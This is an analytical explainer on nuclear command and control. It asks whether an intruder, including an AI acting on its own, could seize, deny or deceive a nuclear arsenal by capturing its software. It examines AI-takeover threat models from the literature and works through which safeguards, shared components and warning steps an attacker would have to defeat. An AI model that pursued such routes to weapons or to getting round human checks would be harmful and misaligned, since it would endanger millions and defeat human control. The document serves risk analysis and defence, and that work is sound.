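# Artificial intelligence, software capture and the control of nuclear arsenals

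## What does it take to control a nuclear arsenal?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links through which a state's leaders receive warning of an attack, decide what to do, and send or withhold nuclear orders. All nine nuclear-armed states have some version of it. The American system is the best publicly documented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), some estimates put it at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and the Congressional Budget Office expects their upkeep and modernisation to cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

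Many of those systems are computers or depend on them. This raises the possibility of software capture, in which someone gains effective command of the programs an arsenal depends on without taking physical possession of any weapon. The intruder might then try to use or redirect the weapons (seizure), stop them from working (denial), or feed false information to the people who command them (deception), which are very different feats. States may build artificial intelligence into their command systems, and attackers may use it against those systems. Whether control of the software would amount to control of the weapons depends first on what the software does between a warning and a launch, and what is left to people, codes and hardware.

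### What the arsenal is for

*The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines nuclear deterrence as the strategy of preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences. The United States spreads its weapons across missiles in silos, missiles on submarines, and bombers so that no single attack could destroy them all.

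That spread serves a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. States usually get one by keeping submarines at sea, where they are hard to find. But the surviving weapons also need a working command system. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) points out that much of the literature on nuclear strategy treats a secure second strike as easy to obtain, and that weak command systems undermine this assumption. A submarine that survives an attack but never receives orders from anyone with the authority to give them adds little to deterrence.

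A disarming strike is an attempt to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A second-strike capability exists to defeat such an attack. The strike need not hit every warhead if it can cut the warheads off from their commanders. Strategists call an attack that kills or isolates the leaders a decapitation.

Two states are in a state of mutual assured destruction when each could survive a first strike and still devastate the other. This requires neither a treaty nor either side's approval. It lasts as long as each government believes that the other's retaliation would arrive, so it depends on those beliefs as well as on weapons that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on submarines.

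Crisis stability is the narrower condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. It can break down even between governments that both want peace, if one of them fears that by waiting it will lose its weapons or its means of ordering their use. Arceneaux describes this pressure on states with vulnerable command systems, which have reason to use their weapons before an adversary can prevent it.

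### The work of NC3

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the President's exercise of authority over the weapons, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the means of transmitting that authority. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, divides the work into five functions. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, describes them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

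- Situation monitoring is the collection and assessment of information about forces, possible targets and events of interest around the world.
- Planning produces and revises the options for using nuclear weapons.
- Decision-making covers the review and consultation that come before a choice.
- Force management means assigning, training, supplying and maintaining the nuclear forces.
- Force direction puts the decision into effect, and it includes orders to stop, disable or destroy weapons as well as orders to fire them.

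Only force direction launches weapons, but monitoring and planning determine what a leader believes is happening and which options are available. Force management routinely brings technicians and new equipment into contact with the system. Cortino and Murphy add that the five functions will be hard to separate in a real crisis, when operators have little time and conflicting information.

Nobody designed the American system as a whole. It began in the 1950s with a line of radars across the Arctic to detect Soviet bombers. The Air Force added new radars when the Soviet Union built missiles that the first ones could not detect, then satellites in the 1970s, then mobile command posts and protection against electromagnetic pulse in the 1980s. Cortino and Murphy call the result a patchwork. The system's boundaries are also unclear. Shanahan notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate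 NC3 systems, and that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed, or could feed, into the nuclear ones.

### Always and never

Insiders sum up the demands on this patchwork as the "always/never" rule. In the wording of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, another chapter of the same handbook, a weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. The assurance that weapons will work when legitimately ordered is positive control. The assurance that nobody can use them without a legitimate order is negative control. (Pentagon documents sometimes use "positive control" more loosely, for secure custody of a weapon in general.)

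The two conflict because most things that make a weapon easier to fire on command also make it easier to fire without one. Arceneaux gives two examples. Leaders can give lower commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons in advance, called pre-delegation, which speeds up the response to an attack but leaves fewer people to prevent a mistake. Or they can add layers of approval, which guards against misuse but slows the response and leaves the arsenal exposed to decapitation. Lindsay (2019) makes a similar point about hardware in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*: weapons that are ready at a moment's notice are more likely to go off inadvertently, while an enemy is more likely to destroy or deactivate weapons kept disconnected under many safeguards.

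Some measures help one side of the rule with little harm to the other. Spare communication links and airborne command posts, for example, support "always" without loosening any lock. The Pentagon keeps a small fleet of E-4B aircraft, converted airliners from which leaders could run a war if the fixed centres were destroyed. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is always in the air, but the Department of Defense says only that one can take off within minutes. Usually, however, the same equipment has to meet both demands, and Department of Defense rules forbid officials to make a decision about safety, security or control without considering its effect on the other two.

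The Pentagon sets numerical limits on the risk of accidental nuclear detonation. Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident such as a fire or a crash. The handbook chapter gives no such figure for deliberate misuse, and it is hard to see how anyone could calculate one, because a person who wants to fire a weapon without authority, or to keep it from firing, may, unlike lightning, study it for years.

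### A launch order, from warning to missile

If a rival launched missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then follow the missiles in mid-flight.

Programs and people share the next stage. The Department of Defense describes a correlation step, which combines the sensor data with intelligence about possibly hostile events, and then a warning step, in which automated displays show the result and staff confirm it by speaking to the sensor sites. Speaking to the sites lets staff check the evidence without relying on the displays. The procedure also involves looking for two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. However, the correlation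 step combines the data from both sources.

The commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, then assesses whether an attack on North America is in progress. The assessment goes by emergency conference to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

Only the US President can decide to use the country's nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule that decision. Military officers must follow legal orders, and doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and changes to the order than to refusal. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he was part of the chain of communication, not the chain of command. An aide who stays close to the President carries the "football", a case that reportedly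 holds prepared war plans. The President may choose one of these plans or, given time, ask the military for an alternative.

A President may have little time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. If the United States wants to fire before the attack damages its weapons and command system, some analysts estimate that the President has less than ten minutes to understand the warning and decide. The President can also wait, because submarines may survive an attack and bombers can leave their bases early. The Congressional Research Service reports an unresolved dispute about whether the option to launch quickly makes war by mistake more likely or gives the President more flexibility.

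After making the decision, the President reads out identifying codes, reportedly from a card known as the "biscuit". Officers at the Pentagon use the codes to confirm who is speaking, but the codes cannot show whether the warning was true.

People then turn the choice into orders. US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear operations, implements the selected plan, and an emergency action message goes out to the forces over some combination of land lines, radio, satellites and relay aircraft. Missile and submarine crews cannot launch without a code from outside, and bomber crews need one to release a nuclear weapon, so using the weapons requires both a code and people willing to act on it. An E-6B aircraft can launch the land-based missiles if the underground control centres cannot.

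The final steps take place inside the weapon, in switches that engineers call stronglinks. Each switch opens only when it receives its own complicated pattern of electrical pulses, and any other pattern locks it. The pattern for the first switch represents human intent. The weapon does not store this pattern, and a human must enter it. The second switch responds to the warhead's flight. A sensing device, which may use accelerometers, checks without human involvement whether the warhead is on its intended path.

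In this public account, software is most prominent before the President decides, when it gathers and presents the warning. After the decision, control depends more on codes, crews and physical switches. But crews also need equipment to read their messages, and a code offers little protection if the machine that checks it is compromised. This division may also change, because the Department of Defense wants modern NC3 systems to operate on internet-like networks.

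### Locks, codes and pairs of people

Three of the safeguards in this chain need a closer look because much of the later argument depends on what they can and cannot stop.

A permissive action link is a coded lock, built into a nuclear weapon or attached to it, that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without authorisation. The codes that missile and submarine crews need for a launch serve a related purpose for the whole weapon system. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) gives use control a modest purpose, to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. Delay is useful because it gives armed guards time to arrive. The Pentagon does not install every feature on every weapon, but some weapons also have a disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion, and some have a protection system that automatically wrecks vital components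 when it senses tampering.

The two-person rule requires at least two people whom the government has screened and cleared to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. The rule suits work that a colleague can watch. It would protect much less if a task moved into a program that neither person could inspect, even if both were still present.

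Message authentication checks that an order comes from someone entitled to give it and that nobody has altered it on the way. In outline, the sender and receiver hold matching secret material beforehand, and the receiver checks the message against it. The President's card and the codes in an order to the crews both work this way. Authentication is a strong defence against an impostor, but it does not protect against a real President who gives an order because of false information, since the order would be authentic and every lock further down the chain would open as designed.

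### Who can launch, and when

States settle the tension between always and never in different ways. Analysts used to ask whether a government delegates the use of its weapons. Arceneaux thinks they should ask when it does, since soldiers in any country must eventually do the firing. Under what he calls delegative control, commanders have usable weapons in peacetime. Under conditional control they get them early in a crisis, and under assertive control only late, perhaps after heavy conventional fighting. By "use" he means the physical ability to fire, which commanders may have before they have permission.

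China is Arceneaux's example of assertive control. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, commands the missile force directly. Warheads have historically been kept apart from their missiles, in storage sites where a political commissar releases them only on orders from the leadership. John Lewis and Xue Litai, whom Arceneaux quotes, report that a failed verification at any step automatically aborts a launch, so automation can also serve the "never" side. Separate storage leaves the force vulnerable, because an enemy may strike before the warheads are mounted on the missiles. This pattern could change as China builds up its forces and adopts new technology. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* records that China is working such technology into a much simpler system than the American one.

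The United States does not fit the scheme neatly. Only one person can authorize a launch, yet crews are stationed with fully assembled missiles every day of the year. The United States uses codes to prevent an unauthorized launch, while China has relied on storing warheads away from missiles. This difference matters for software risks because, even if a forged message deceived a crew, someone would still have to take a stored warhead out of its tunnel and attach it to a missile.

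American officials, concerned about Pakistan's domestic extremism and its doctrine of using nuclear weapons first, offered the country permissive action link technology, which locks weapons against unauthorised use. Pakistan refused, Arceneaux writes, because it suspected that the Americans would embed something that could disable its weapons. The suspicion was reasonable, whether or not it was correct, because a device that blocks unauthorised use can also block authorised use if the wrong party understands it better than the owner does. Pakistan developed its own equivalent, which its forces may be able to bypass in a crisis. Britain also declined the American technology, preferring to trust the professionalism of its armed forces.

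The timing of delegation affects crisis stability. Arceneaux classes Russia as conditional. He says it stores warheads away from its ballistic missiles in peacetime and would probably move them to the bases and remove the technical locks early in a crisis. Western intelligence might mistake this for preparation to fire. An attack on the mobilising forces would then give Russia a reason to use them before losing them, even though neither side had set out to start a nuclear war. Assertive control avoids much of this risk, but a government that keeps authority at the top has to plan for the loss of its leaders. It can name successors, delegate in advance or, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, build a system meant to help it retaliate after its leaders are lost.

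### Older automation and AI

Computers have been part of this work almost from the start. In the late 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE) used one of the first computer networks to link American warning systems to the centres that controlled interceptor aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles. Automation of that kind follows rules engineers wrote. Given the same inputs in the same state, it does the same thing, and when it goes wrong somebody can in principle find the faulty line of code. But Lindsay warns that people can fail to foresee how tightly connected systems will behave even when every routine in them is deterministic, and that an intruder can use a computer that follows its instructions perfectly for spying or sabotage.

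The artificial intelligence that matters for nuclear command today consists of programs that get much of their behaviour from training on data. Examples are image-recognition systems that search satellite pictures for missile launchers, large language models that draft assessments, and agents that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. No one wrote the rule by which such a program decides that a shape is a launcher, so it can't be checked by reading it. Shanahan worries about behaviour that emerges when several such models interact, and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which he expects to be worst under the stress and time pressure of a crisis. In September 2025 he judged language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. Better models may well be less brittle, though it is less obvious that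 they will be less opaque.

Where AI is used matters as much as what kind it is. Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, objects in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* to the slogan "no AI in NC3". He expects AI to greatly improve early warning and detection, and would exclude it only from the decision to use the weapons. Shanahan is less comfortable with that distinction. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it almost certain that AI would enter neighbouring intelligence and surveillance systems. A President could then make the decision personally, as every official policy requires, but base it on an assessment that an AI had shaped without anyone in the room knowing.

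## When would capturing the software amount to capturing the weapons?

The same software breach could lead to three different outcomes. An intruder could mislead the President with a bad assessment, but the President would still command the weapons. Firing the missiles without any President would be much harder, and keeping them in their silos during a war would be a different task again. Whether capturing the software amounts to capturing the weapons therefore depends a good deal on what has to happen after the breach.

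### Four premises

The strongest form of the claim is that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal's software controls the weapons. This holds only if four things are true.

1. Software can actuate the weapons. The output of some program is enough to arm, aim or fire them.
2. An intruder can reach that program and change what it does.
3. No independent gate stands in the way. A gate is any check that has to succeed before the weapon will work, such as a code, a crew or a switch in the warhead. It is independent if beating the other gates gives no help in beating it.
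4. The owner cannot take control back in time.

The argument fails if any one of these premises is false. An intruder who breaks into a program that orders spare parts does not gain control of the weapons, nor does one who sends a well-forged order to a crew that refuses to believe it. The same premises apply whether the intruder is a foreign intelligence service, a disloyal contractor or an AI acting on its own account.

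The strong claim is about seizure, but denial and deception can also undermine what an arsenal's owner needs from the system. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019), an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists three requirements: authorised people must always be able to detect threats that call for a nuclear response, they must always be able to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch. Deception defeats the first requirement, denial the second and seizure the third.

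Avin and Amadae use "trusted computing base", a term from computer security, for everything that must work properly for these requirements to hold. Its size depends on the requirement. Few systems can send a launch order, but many more can affect what a leader believes, and the essay includes even the networks that carry news to civilian officials.

### Where the idea comes from

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem described a version of the idea in his 1959 novel *Investigation*. Turchin and Denkenberger translate the passage in their 2018 book chapter, *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*. A character describes a nuclear arms race that has reached its limit. Only the command staff's brain is left to improve, and since nobody can improve a human brain, each side builds a strategic computer. A machine that sees ten moves ahead always beats one that sees eight or nine, so each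 side must keep enlarging its own. The machine needs more and more data about society, and begins to ask for steel and loans. A parliament that stopped to debate the loans would give the other side the lead, so parliaments lose their say. The two machines end up playing an endless game with the Earth as the board, and the protagonist concludes that nuclear war would be better.

In Lem's story, each government removes its own gates because they slow it down, so no intruder has to break in. That is a serious argument about the third premise, and the pressure for speed he describes is relevant to how far states will automate. But he took from chess the assumption that deeper foresight always wins, and generals, unlike chess players, do not see their opponent's whole position.

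Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, asked how somebody might deliberately create a malevolent AI. They mention nuclear weapons in two places. First, they list design choices likely to produce such an AI even without bad intentions, including putting a system in charge of critical infrastructure such as nuclear weapons. Later, they briefly discuss military force, which they think a malevolent AI is "very unlikely" to use unless all other options fail, because armies are hard to hide. If it did, they expect it to exploit weak security at nuclear storage sites and the people who work there, which is closer to theft than to software capture.

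They say that any sufficiently advanced AI could manage it "with ease", since officers and even civilians have breached security before. The reports they cite include an 82-year-old who exposed lapses at nuclear facilities and launch officers suspended over cheating. These incidents are embarrassing, but none of them tested a coded lock, and someone who gets through a fence is still far from being able to detonate the weapons behind it.

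Turchin and Denkenberger cite the same paper for the view that an AI "will probably seize existing nuclear weapons" or build small, sophisticated ones. Their paraphrase makes this sound like a forecast, although force was a last resort in the original paper.

Their own contribution is a list of five functions that an advanced military AI would probably have:

- strategic planning
- direct control of all the units in a country's defences, with nuclear weapons named among them
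- nuclear deterrence, made up of early warning and a "dead hand" system for retaliation
- the design and manufacture of new weapons
- cyberweapons, which might switch off an adversary's AI or other critical infrastructure

Direct control would fully satisfy the first premise. Turchin and Denkenberger note that such a system could spread a wrong command even without an intruder. They also expect false alarms to be harder for people to recognise when an AI runs the warning system. But their list is a prediction. They write that some of the functions on it already exist, but they do not say that control of nuclear weapons is one of them or discuss which codes, crews or switches would remain between the AI and a warhead.

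The idea of capturing nuclear weapons through their software appeals to people who study global catastrophes because governments have already built the weapons, so anyone able to command them would avoid that expense. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. They doubt that autonomous "killer robots" will reach that threshold soon, because of what it would take to produce enough of them. They see much more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons.

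### Testing the premises

The first premise is weak in the case of seizure because, according to the public account of the American system, software can carry a launch order but cannot complete one by itself. An intruder who controlled every computer inside the warhead would still have to get the pulse pattern that signals human intent from somewhere else.

The intruder would also face several kinds of barriers. Avin and Amadae note that if arming a weapon takes two people, an attacker has to compromise two insiders instead of one. If an air gap separates a system from every network, somebody has to physically reach the machine. They regard no computer system as perfectly secure. Security measures make an attack require too many resources or too much risk to be practical under most conditions, and nobody can currently guarantee even that for a nuclear command system as a whole. By reducing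 the resources an attacker needs, AI might turn an "effectively secure" system into an "effectively insecure" one. However, they concede that it is not always easy to trace a path from a breach in a peripheral system to an unauthorised launch.

If the gates did fail, the owner would have little hope of recovering. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so the intruder would need control for only a few minutes, and a single missile would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

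Denial is easier than seizure in one respect, because designers make nuclear weapons fail safe. A stronglink locks if it receives the wrong pattern, and in the Chinese procedure a failed verification aborts the launch. An intruder who cannot produce the right signal may still prevent a launch by sending a wrong one. Some safeguards against seizure therefore make an arsenal more vulnerable to denial. Pakistan refused American locks because it feared this kind of denial.

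In another respect, blocking launches is harder than causing one, because stopping a single missile achieves almost nothing. An attacker who hopes to escape retaliation has to stop nearly all of them at once, even though orders can travel by several routes, and keep them stopped for as long as the war lasts. Avin and Amadae find it about as difficult to describe how an adversary would block an authorised launch as how one would cause an unauthorised launch. In peacetime, the owner also has time for repairs, and engineers can use an outage to find what needs fixing, so blocking launches is most useful to someone who is about to attack.

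An attacker could deceive a leader into ordering a launch by capturing a program that people believe, even if that program cannot operate any weapon. Codes and crews do not protect against a real order, so the checks that matter are those made before the leader decides, such as a second kind of sensor, a telephone call to the radar site, or an officer who thinks the data look odd. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, list computer mistakes among the main causes of past nuclear near misses and credit quick human intervention with preventing war, as when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov stepped in during a false alarm in 1983.

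The same paper describes nuclear weapons as among the most automated weapon systems, with almost every decision made in advance because the weapons must be launched immediately. This is too strong for the United States, where a President who chooses to wait and rely on the submarines has hours to discover a deception.

Successful deception also falls short of control over the weapons. A leader who sees false signs of an attack might hold fire or choose a war plan the deceiver did not expect. False information can make a launch more likely, but it does not reliably let the deceiver choose the targets.

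### The arithmetic of gates

A example with made-up numbers shows how much it matters whether the gates are independent. Nobody outside a few governments knows the real figures, and perhaps nobody inside them does either. Suppose that a weapon has four gates and that an order travels along a path with four links. Suppose also that an intruder has a 0.1 chance of defeating each gate and the same chance of breaking each link.

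| What the intruder has to do | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure: defeat four independent gates | 0.1⁴ | 0.0001 |
| Seizure: defeat one program on which all four gates depend | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Denial: break any one of four links in a single command path | 1 − 0.9⁴ | 0.34 |
| Denial: break three independent paths of four links each | (1 − 0.9⁴)³ | 0.04 |
| Denial: break three paths that have one link in common | 0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.9³)³ | 0.12 |
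| Deception: fool two independent kinds of sensor | 0.1² | 0.01 |
| Deception: spoil the evidence of either sensor | 1 − 0.9² | 0.19 |

With a single command path, an intruder is more than 3,000 times as likely to succeed at denial as at seizure, because seizure needs every attempt to work and denial needs only one. Spare paths reduce the probability of a successful denial from 0.34 to 0.04, which is why command systems have so many of them.

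The most important change in the table occurs when one program runs all four gates, which raises the intruder's chance of seizure from one in ten thousand to one in ten. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly independent safeguards fail together because they share a component. An inspector who only counted the gates would not detect this weakness, because the warhead would still have all four.

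This can happen even if the gates share only one tool. Suppose four gates are separate except for a maintenance tool that technicians use on all of them, and the intruder has a 0.01 chance of corrupting it. The chance of seizure is then about 0.01, a hundred times what it would be if the gates were fully separate. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tool, so making each gate stronger would hardly help. Sharing also raises the risk by a larger factor when the gates are stronger. Putting all four on one program would raise the risk of seizure a thousandfold if the chance of defeating each gate were 0.1, and a millionfold if it were 0.01.

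People can be common-mode components too. Two officers who must agree are two gates if each learns what is happening from a separate source, but for the purposes of deception they are much closer to one gate if both rely on the same screen. The correlation step in the American warning system is a similar weak point. An intruder who could alter it would not need to spoof the satellites and the radars separately, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

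The last row of the table covers a less familiar kind of deception, in which an intruder keeps a real attack from being confirmed. The intruder can do this by spoiling just one of the two kinds of sensor, whereas a false alarm passes the two-sensor check only if both are fooled. Requiring more evidence before anyone believes a warning therefore protects against war by mistake but also makes it easier to cast doubt on a real attack.

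The example leaves out factors that could make its figures too high or too low. An intruder who fails at one gate may set off an alarm and get no second chance, which would make the figures too high. But a large arsenal offers many targets. If there were 400 missiles, each behind four gates of its own, and an intruder could try them all unnoticed, the chance of getting at least one would be about 0.04. Denial, by contrast, becomes harder as the number of missiles grows, because the attacker must stop every one, so an attacker would hope to find a fault common to all of them.

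### What Ukraine had, and what it lacked

When the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten, for a total of 1,240 warheads on 176 missiles. There were also 44 long-range bombers. Estimates of the number of cruise missiles that went with them run from 588 to more than 1,000, according to Budjeryn (2022) in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*. She puts the number of shorter-range tactical weapons at about 2,600, which Moscow had taken away by May 1992.

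Ukraine could not fire any of the long-range missiles. In Arms Control Today's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (2022), Budjeryn, a historian of the episode, attributes this to the lines of command, which ran from the units in Ukraine to Moscow and bypassed the republic's own authorities. Before independence, those authorities did not know everything that was deployed there. The German Marshall Fund's *Ukraine Was Right to Give Up its Nuclear Weapons* emphasizes permissive action links, which meant that only Moscow could trigger the weapons.

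When the Soviet Union broke up, shared control of its nuclear weapons existed mostly on paper. The American Secretary of State, James Baker, wanted the weapons to remain under "a single unified authority", which he said could make its decisions collectively. The new states agreed that the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan would decide jointly on any nuclear use, over a special telephone. But Sinovets and Budjeryn report that the launch authority itself lay with the Russian President, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces. Yeltsin then allegedly signed a secret decree that let him order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. The evidence for the decree is a remark by Kazakhstan's president to the French foreign minister, so the claim may be wrong. Even without the decree, Ukraine's leader had no known way to enforce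 his right to be consulted.

In Ukraine, physical custody of the nuclear weapons shifted before control of the codes did. The Belfer Center's *Budapest Memorandum at 25* reports that by mid-1993 many missile units there, including some that held the warheads, had taken Ukrainian military oaths, while Moscow kept operational control.

Sources disagree about how long the locks would have held. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) claims that Ukraine could have broken the Russian codes and gained complete operational control within 12 to 18 months, but it attributes this to unnamed "Western analysts", so the figure deserves some suspicion. There is wider agreement that Ukraine could have taken control eventually. The Belfer Center thinks that Ukraine could have built what it was missing in a relatively short time, and Budjeryn told *Arms Control Today* that it could technically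 have taken control with some effort. Ukraine was unusually well qualified, since a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had made the SS-24s. Locks of this kind cause delay, but a state with the weapons on its own territory has time to work on getting past them.

Ukraine may never have seriously tested the locks. The Federation of American Scientists records that the government at first said it intended to gain operational control of the strategic weapons, and the Belfer Center mentions reports of attempts to do so. But Sinovets and Budjeryn, who worked from archives and interviews, found very little interest in keeping the weapons as a deterrent. Ukraine's leaders mostly wanted Russia and the United States to recognise that the weapons were Ukraine's to give up, and to pay for them. In 1994 Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and by 1996 the last warheads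 had gone to Russia.

Breaking the codes would not have been enough to give Ukraine a usable arsenal. Budjeryn points out that the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres and more, so they could not credibly threaten most of the Russian targets that Ukraine might have cared about. Ukraine also lacked the plants to maintain the warheads and eventually replace them. The Belfer Center adds that Russia might have used force to stop a Ukrainian bid for control. Anyone who captured an arsenal through its software would also need more than the ability to fire the weapons.

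### Could control without possession last?

Russia was in the opposite position. For several years it controlled missiles in Ukraine, and from 1993 many of the people guarding them had sworn loyalty to Ukraine. So control without possession can last for a while. It did in this case because Moscow had built the system and knew how to run it, the United States wanted the same outcome, and Ukraine was willing to negotiate. Even then, Moscow's control was probably incomplete, because once the crews had changed their oaths it could not be certain that they would carry out an order that Kyiv opposed.

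If an intruder got in through software, the owner would still have the silos, the guards, the power supply and the engineers who understood the equipment. After discovering the intrusion, the owner could disconnect the affected systems, send the crews away from their consoles or take the warheads off the missiles. The intruder's control would last only until somebody noticed and acted, unless the intruder could also keep armed people out of the building.

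That might be long enough for an intruder who wants to fire a missile at once, but the time limit is a serious obstacle to using captured weapons as a threat. To blackmail anyone, the intruder has to reveal the capture and then keep control of the weapons while the victim decides what to do and the owner looks for the breach. Secret access could last much longer, perhaps for years, but it gives no bargaining power while it remains secret. A state or an AI that wanted to take over a rival's arsenal through its software and then rule by threatening to use it would therefore need much more than the ability to launch.

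A shortage of people near the weapons could weaken this argument. A guard at a silo can pull out a cable, but a weapon on an uncrewed vehicle far out at sea might stay under an intruder's control until the owner found it. The argument could also be weakened by the fact that the owner can't use weapons that have been disconnected. If the owner disconnects half the arsenal as a precaution during a crisis, an intruder might be satisfied with that result. A convincing rumour of a breach could have some of the same effect.

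### Chemical and biological weapons

Controlling software is not a general route to controlling weapons of mass destruction, because it mostly would not work for chemical and biological weapons. A shell filled with nerve agent will work for whoever has the shell and a gun to fire it. Such weapons do not normally have a coded lock that a distant headquarters opens, or a dedicated national network that carries the order to use them. Anyone who wanted a stockpile would have to seize it physically, and there would be little software worth disabling apart from that of the ordinary guns and aircraft that deliver the weapons. There are also few ready arsenals to capture, since most states have renounced both kinds of weapon by treaty.

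The danger of deception carries over more readily from nuclear weapons to chemical and biological ones. A government could believe a false report that its enemy had used nerve gas, or that a natural outbreak of disease was an attack. It would usually have longer to check than a President facing a missile warning, because it would seldom have to retaliate within minutes. Doctors and laboratories could use that time to examine patients and samples.

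Software matters more when weapons are being produced. In their classification of AI risks, Turchin and Denkenberger mention factories that make toxic chemicals after a computer virus infects their control systems, and a machine presented by the biologist Craig Venter that could "print" a flu virus from digital information without human participation. In both examples the intruder creates a new weapon, so there is no existing owner protecting it with codes, crews and guards. The relevant safeguards are those of laboratories and factories, which vary widely between sites.

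Pistono and Yampolskiy think that designing a deadly virus or bacterium would be one of the easiest ways for an AI to exterminate humanity if it wanted to. In their scenario, nanobots activate the germ worldwide at once by wireless signal, so it is weak evidence that this path would be easy. But the underlying comparison is reasonable, because an attacker who only wants to kill people has no particular need for nuclear weapons, which their owners have spent decades learning to lock.

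The premises fit an ordinary chemical plant better than a chemical arsenal. In a plant, programs open valves and set temperatures, often without human action. Equipment that works independently of those programs, such as a relief valve that opens under pressure, may still hinder an intruder.

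## How much of the launch chain have states given to machines, and why might they give more?

No government has acknowledged letting a program decide to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union probably came closest, but its system still seems to have left the last step to an officer. Programs do much of the work that comes before a decision, however, and the United States is giving them more of it. This matters for software capture because an intruder who takes over a program gains only the powers its owner gave it.

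### Machines in the American system

Automated warning goes back to the first American missile-warning radars, designed in the mid-1950s. Their returns were too cluttered for operators to interpret unaided, so machines filtered them first. By the 1970s, satellites could automatically recognise the heat of a missile's exhaust. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) treats these systems as the forerunners of AI in nuclear command, but thinks the speed and scope of current AI make it far harder to judge which uses are safe.

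Many parts of the American system still use analogue technology, which the Pentagon is only now replacing with digital systems. Changing what an analogue circuit does usually requires altering the circuit itself, whereas a digital one may need only new code. Hays expects the digital systems to be faster and easier to connect, but they also bring weaknesses in networks and supply chains that the old ones either lacked or had in another form. Even without AI, the replacement would give an intruder more software to capture.

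Some AI is already in the launch chain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports the findings of a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists from government, universities and think tanks. They found that the United States uses "classic" AI, which follows rules that people wrote, to combine data from several command centres for early warning, and that it is probably also exploring systems that learn from data. The specialists could not establish whether it was considering generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

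Newer projects would use machine-learning models in missile warning. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes both projects. Better filtering could prevent a dangerous false alarm, but a filter could also discard tracks of real missiles if it makes a mistake or somebody has tampered with it.

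The public record on AI in nuclear planning consists mostly of stated intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Hays suggests that such tools could simulate how an adversary might react to an American move, or identify options a leader had overlooked. He also says that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command.

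AI may also defend the networks. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is developing software agents that protect critical military networks without waiting for a human operator, and Hays thinks AI could route messages around jamming or a cyberattack faster than people can. One risk he lists is that a program rearranging the links might accidentally cut out someone who is supposed to take part in a decision. The authority to use the weapons would then shift in practice without anyone intending it. A defensive program also needs permission to change the network it protects, which would make it a valuable target for capture.

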